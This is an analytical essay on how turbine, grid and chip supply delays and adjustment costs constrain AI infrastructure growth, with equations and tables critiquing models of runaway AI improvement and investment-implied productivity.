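Siemens Energy's executives believe the shortage will last and that high demand, coming from many industries, could continue through 2035 (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026). The company's finance chief called the trend structural in Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026). Executives have an interest in predicting high demand, but the company is also spending its own money on factories. Euronext reports that data-centre operators and Middle Eastern buyers together placed about half of its turbine orders in one recent quarter, so its customers are less varied than the executives suggest.

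McDonald (2026), writing for the asset manager Janus Henderson in *Data center power*, argues in more detail that most of a utility's connection backlog never becomes usable power. Of 157 gigawatts in 259 American projects, he expects only 85 by 2030, because transformers, cooling water and skilled workers are scarce. He is responding to people who fear overbuilding, who point out that utilities' backlogs contain nearly twice the capacity that forecasts of AI power demand require.

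That is a good argument against counting every request as future supply, but it does not show that demand will exceed the 85 gigawatts, because the demand forecasts could also be too high. McDonald also expects annual additions to fall from 25 gigawatts in 2027 to 13 in 2030. If they do, data centres will need less new power equipment each year just as makers finish expanding. However, his list dates from January 2026, when developers had not yet announced many of the projects that could open in 2030.

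The queue may be inflated because early orders prompt more early orders and because buyers are ordering so far ahead. In 2025 alone, American buyers ordered 51 gigawatts of large turbines, equal to 60 per cent of the gas capacity that Luckow expects North America to bring online through 2030. Luckow also warns that local and state resistance makes data-centre demand uncertain. If several large developers cut their plans at once, turbine makers would lose both new orders and some existing reservations.

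Which view is right makes little difference to turbine deliveries before 2030. If buyers cancelled a third of GE Vernova's 122 gigawatts and nobody placed another order, the remaining 81 gigawatts would still keep its factories at their planned output until about April 2030. The cancellations would change who receives the turbines, and the last buyer in the queue would get one about 16 months earlier.

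The two views give different forecasts after 2030. If the shortage lasts, GE Vernova has good reason to finish expanding to 30 gigawatts a year and add more. If orders collapse before it has spent most of the money, it could stop at 24 gigawatts. A forecast for the mid-2030s should also subtract the capacity that servicing will use, unless the company has committed to more factories by then.

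## What delays and costs imply for long-run AI growth

Manufacturers' order books and factory plans extend only to the early 2030s. Forecasts beyond then depend on whether capacity can keep growing as fast as spending on it, and on whether AI will eventually speed up its own supply. Jafari and colleagues wrote their equations for orders, backlog and capacity to study an extreme version of this problem, in which AI improves itself ever faster.

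### Capacity, capital and runaway improvement

Let I be the capability of AI, and suppose it improves at the rate

dI/dt = aI^p

If p is 1 or less, capability is finite at every date. If p is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential because each gain raises the growth rate, and capability in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from I = 1 with a at 0.1 per year, that takes 20 years if p is 1.5 and 10 years if p is 2. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

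Jafari and colleagues build p from several parts:

p = direct feedback + αv_C + βv_D + εv_E

Direct feedback measures how strongly capability raises its own rate of improvement when resources are fixed, for instance through better algorithms. The weights α, β and ε measure how much compute, data and energy contribute. Each v is a capital elasticity, the percentage by which the corresponding resource rises when capital rises by one per cent.

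Theorem 4 puts an upper limit on these elasticities when adjustment costs are strictly convex, with a marginal cost that rises without limit, and suppliers' prices rise with total orders. Under these conditions, no resource can grow proportionally faster than capital in the long run, so each v is at most 1. If either friction keeps binding for arbitrarily long periods, v is below 1.

The values of v can determine whether runaway growth is possible. For example, if direct feedback is 0.5 and the three weights add up to 0.7, growth can run away when every v is 1 (p = 1.2) but not when every v is 0.5 (p = 0.85).

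The limit applies to gigawatts, or to chips of constant quality, but not to computing power, because the theorem holds the base price fixed while real chips improve. If capital and gigawatts both grow by 50 per cent a year and compute per watt grows by 40 per cent, compute grows by 110 per cent, an elasticity of 1.8. Jafari and colleagues' own method for estimating v_C from data can also give a figure above 1, because it adds efficiency gains to the growth in chip supply.

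A harder problem is that, under the second part of the theorem, capital grows at most exponentially, because lenders cap borrowing and charge for it. Capital is therefore finite at every date, as are the compute and energy it buys, so only direct feedback above 1 could make capability infinite. In the example, direct feedback is 0.5, so growth could not run away even with p at 1.2. The formula for p relies on capital and capability always rising in the same proportion, which the limit on capital rules out near the end of a runaway.

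The proof of the limit on capital also has a gap. It caps profit based on the amount of capital, but in the same model more capable AI produces more output from the same capital. If profits rise with capability, capital can grow faster than exponentially and the resource terms matter again. The rest of this section considers that case.

### Speed in gigawatts and speed in per cent

Jafari and colleagues make the adjustment cost depend on the absolute speed of expansion, in gigawatts per year. With a quadratic cost, and ignoring retirements, their capacity equation becomes

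dC/dt + k(dC/dt)² = deliveries

When deliveries are large, the squared term dominates and dC/dt is close to √(deliveries/k). If orders grow at a rate g, deliveries eventually do too, and capacity then grows at half that rate because the square root of e^(gt) is e^(gt/2). If orders double every year, for example, capacity eventually grows by only 41 per cent a year. If k is 1/4, deliveries of 120 gigawatts a year add 20 gigawatts a year to capacity, but adding 200 gigawatts a year requires deliveries of 10,200 gigawatts a year.

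Rising prices have a similar effect. If the price rises linearly with total orders, spending eventually becomes proportional to the square of orders, so orders grow at half the rate of spending. With both frictions, capacity grows at a quarter of the rate of spending.

The result changes if the adjustment cost depends on how fast a firm expands relative to its existing capacity. In Hayashi's model, a firm twice as large that adds twice as much capacity pays twice the adjustment cost. *GATE* makes the same assumption. At a steady growth rate, the adjustment cost then adds a constant percentage to the price of each unit of capacity. Capacity and spending therefore grow at the same rate, and the capital elasticity is 1 even though the firm pays adjustment costs every year.

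Proportional adjustment costs still slow growth. If owners spend half the value of their existing capacity on new capacity each year and nothing wears out, capacity grows by 50 per cent a year without adjustment costs, 41 per cent with GATE's settings for ordinary capital, and 25 per cent with its steeper settings for compute.

The two forms also differ in whether they can stop a runaway. Let spending rise with the power p of capacity, so that p above 1 means growth feeds on itself more than proportionally, and let the adjustment cost have exponent n. When the cost dominates,

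- with an absolute cost, dC/dt is proportional to C^(p/n);
- with a proportional cost, dC/dt is proportional to C^(1 + (p − 1)/n).

If p is 1.5 and the cost is quadratic (n = 2), the exponent on C is 0.75 with an absolute cost and 1.25 with a proportional cost. An absolute cost prevents a runaway unless p exceeds n, while a proportional cost never does, however steep it is.

### Which form fits the evidence

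For manufactured goods, the proportional form is more plausible over long periods. Two factories that each add a production line should together pay twice what one pays, unless they compete for the same scarce input. Under the absolute form, the thousandth gigawatt added in a year would cost the same for an industry with ten factories as for one with ten thousand.

Chip prices also support this conclusion. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar improved least when additions of computing power were growing fastest in percentage terms, not later, when the additions were much larger. An absolute cost would have produced the opposite pattern, though Nvidia's Blackwell chips could also explain the timing.

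A proportional cost does not seem to fit grid connections. Waits in Northern Virginia, the largest market, are well above the American average, whereas a proportional cost would make another 100 megawatts unusually easy to add there. Existing data centres have used up the network's spare capacity and do not make it easier to expand.

Over a year or two, turbine supply also fits the absolute form, or a plain ceiling, because GE Vernova delivered almost no extra turbines even at higher prices. But given five years, the company can enlarge its factories.

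Chip and turbine output can probably grow roughly in proportion to investment once makers have had time to add capacity, while grid power in crowded regions probably cannot. The scarcer input then limits growth. Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit on the energy elasticity by dividing the growth rate of available power by that of capital. If power grows by 20 per cent a year and capital by 60 per cent, the limit is about 0.39, using log growth rates. The ratio is best measured over many years, because deliveries lag behind spending. It is too low in the first years of a boom, and far too high if spending stops while old orders are still arriving.

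### What delay does to a runaway

Delay works differently from cost, and its effect depends on the kind of delay. Consider capacity that grows according to

dC/dt = 0.2C²

with C at 1 today and time in years. Growth starts at 20 per cent a year, and the growth rate doubles whenever capacity doubles. With no delay, capacity becomes infinite in year 5.

Now treat 0.2C² as orders, and suppose suppliers deliver them at a constant conversion rate of 0.5, an average wait of two years:

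dq/dt = 0.2C² − 0.5q

dC/dt = 0.5q

With a fixed lead time of two years, deliveries instead depend on capacity two years earlier:

dC/dt = 0.2 × C(t − 2)²

In both cases, let orders have been steady at 0.2 a year until today.

| Year | No delay | Constant conversion rate | Fixed lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | infinite in year 5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
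| 8 | | 11 | 5.6 |
| 10 | | about 140 | 13 |
| 12 | | infinite before year 11 | 43 |
| 14 | | | about 300 |

A constant conversion rate more than doubles the time to infinity but does not remove it. Combining its two equations gives

d²C/dt² + 0.5 dC/dt = 0.1C²

When C is large, the middle term is small relative to the others. Without it, the equation has the solution C = 60/(T − t)², which becomes infinite at time T. Part of every order arrives almost immediately, so even the last and largest orders feed back into growth before T.

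With a fixed two-year lead time, growth over the next two years depends only on capacity over the past two, which is known and finite. Capacity therefore stays finite for those two years and, by the same reasoning, for every two-year period after that. The argument also works for any mixture of lead times, provided that all of them exceed some minimum above zero. Splitting the constant-rate model into several stages does not create such a minimum, because a few orders still pass through every stage almost immediately.

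Equipment such as transformers takes some minimum time to make and install, so a loop that depends entirely on new hardware cannot reach infinity in finite time. This only helps forecasters a little, because with the fixed lead time, capacity still grows sevenfold between years 12 and 14, and about 27-fold in the two years after that.

Lead times also stop limiting the number of expansion rounds if they keep shrinking. Suppose the first round takes two years, and each round improves AI enough to halve the next wait. The rounds then take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and so on, so an unlimited number fit into four years. If no wait can fall below three months, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period.

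### What GATE's simulations show

In the GATE model, investment in compute leads to more automation, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more compute. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the main simulations with default settings, world output grows by more than 20 per cent a year once AI has automated about 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to automate 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

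The simulations hold adjustment costs fixed and vary three other frictions. One reduces the returns that investors expect from research, another makes investors unsure how much work AI can automate, and the third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three in place, the simulated economy still grows by 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, and by over 30 per cent around full automation.

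Users can change the adjustment costs in Epoch AI's online version of the model. The cost formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If buyers spend twice the value of the existing compute in a year, as they did in 2025, the stock grows by 52 per cent before depreciation under the default settings, 91 per cent under the mildest suggested settings and 28 per cent under the harshest. In a full simulation, the differences between settings could be larger or smaller, because investors would also change how much they spend. Epoch AI advises users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and rerun the model, since its solver sometimes fails to find the best plan.

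GATE reaches explosive growth even though its cost curve appears too steep given the 2025 chip data. Proportional convex costs are therefore not enough to prevent such growth in the model, as the algebra above would suggest. But GATE has no delivery delay, so buyers who pay enough receive compute immediately. Real buyers in 2025 could not have obtained a finished power plant that year at any price.

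This helps explain why GATE's best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, close to a quarter of world output, when the five largest American spenders invested $381 billion that year. Accounting for doubts about research returns and automation reduces the planned share of output from 24 to 15 per cent, which is still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but accept that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. A model with a two-year wait and a limit on factory output would be a fairer test, because much of the $25 trillion could only have gone towards orders that suppliers could not yet fill.

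Epoch AI does not treat any of these figures as its forecast. Potlogea and Ho call the default prediction of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

### Reading expected growth from investment

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work in the opposite direction. They take investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as given and ask how productive AI would have to become to justify it.

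| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($bn) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year and spending in 2022 only replaced it, the companies began with 155/0.25, or $620 billion.
2. Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies expand to their desired size in the first year and then replace what wears out. This makes the desired capital 2.7 times the original.
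3. In their model, desired capital rises in proportion to productivity, so the companies must expect AI-sector productivity to rise 2.7-fold as well.

That alone would add about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume an even chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump would raise the gain to 20 per cent, and two would raise it to 58 per cent. They chose these odds to represent maximum uncertainty, so the investment data support only the 5 per cent figure. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* also considers the 5 per cent case the most useful for decisions, and lists adjustment costs among the strong assumptions behind it.

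The timing in step 2 matters a great deal. Because actual spending came late, less of the new equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027. Adding each year's spending in turn and subtracting a quarter for wear gives $2.16 trillion of capital, 3.5 times the original. In Wachter and Wachter's slides, moving the expansion to the end of the period gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0.

Adjustment costs affect the estimate in two opposing ways. If capital costs a third more than in 2022 and companies expect that to last, the same spending buys a quarter less, and under the original timing capital rises only 2.1-fold. But companies must also expect each unit of capital to earn a third more, which in this model raises the required productivity by a further 54 per cent, so the inferred jump is 3.3-fold. High prices for scarce equipment therefore suggest greater optimism among buyers, provided they understand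 what they are paying for.

Wachter and Wachter considered adding the usual quadratic adjustment cost but decided against it because actual investment accelerated. With that cost, a firm responds to a single improvement in productivity by investing most at the start, when it is furthest from its desired size, and then slowing down. For the years after 2028, they assume instead that companies close a third of the gap between their current and desired size each year.

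Repeated good news about AI could explain the acceleration in spending. The frictions covered earlier could also explain it, because suppliers can increase output only so fast and payments due on delivery rise with output. Higher prices would add to spending too. Wachter and Wachter leave the right model of AI adjustment costs to later research, and consider these costs unimportant over 20 years compared with repeated jumps in productivity. That is reasonable if the costs depend on how fast an input grows relative to its existing size, but it would be wrong for an input whose cost depends on the absolute amount added each year, because the shortfall then widens every year.

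These estimates all measure what managers believe, and managers may be too optimistic. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that did not arrive. Each company may also be investing in the hope of winning a market that only one can win.

Anyone using the paper to forecast power should redo its conversion to gigawatts. The paper uses $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which turns the $1.76 trillion of capital in the 5 per cent case into 141 gigawatts. But that is about the cost of the building, land and utility works without servers. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the same capital pays for 59 gigawatts.

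### Could AI shorten the wait?

The strongest argument that AI could shorten these delays is that much of the wait is office work. Engineers draw up designs, grid operators run studies, and officials read applications. These steps already take anywhere from six days, for approval of Abilene's gas plant, to years, for a major air permit. AI that prepared complete applications and ran grid studies overnight could bring slow projects closer to the speed of fast ones. With capable robots, it could eventually speed up work in factories and on building sites too.

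AI can also avoid the wait by making existing chips more useful. In GATE's equations, better software improves every chip already running, while better hardware helps only chips not yet installed. The studies that *GATE* cites found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, software progress during a two-year wait for new hardware makes the existing chips equivalent to between 2.8 and 6.3 times as many. If AI speeds up this research enough, direct feedback could exceed 1 and growth could run away without any new buildings. Nobody knows how far software can improve, and GATE's range for the maximum gain runs from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

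The opposing argument is that when some steps speed up, the remaining steps limit the schedule. If AI cut the grid study for the hypothetical one-gigawatt site from 12 months to one, and every other stage took its average time, the site would open only three months sooner, because the building would not be ready before then. To open the site in a year, the developer would also have to speed up chip production, construction and utility work, all of which involve heavy equipment and physical processes that take time.

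Buyers also spend much of the wait in a queue, which better paperwork does not shorten. AI that makes data centres more profitable brings more buyers into that queue. The average wait for grid power has more than doubled since 2022, while AI has improved enormously. Some delays are deliberate, and faster analysis would not necessarily have prevented the pause on connections in Texas or the blocking of the pipeline in New Mexico.

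Hardware lead times will probably stay close to today's for the rest of this decade, because new factories take years to build and most of the equipment due by 2030 is already on order. Forecasters should therefore use today's lead times to project gigawatts of capacity until 2030, and forecast software gains separately. For the 2030s, a range of lead times is safer than a single estimate, with at least several months for any step that involves making and installing heavy equipment.
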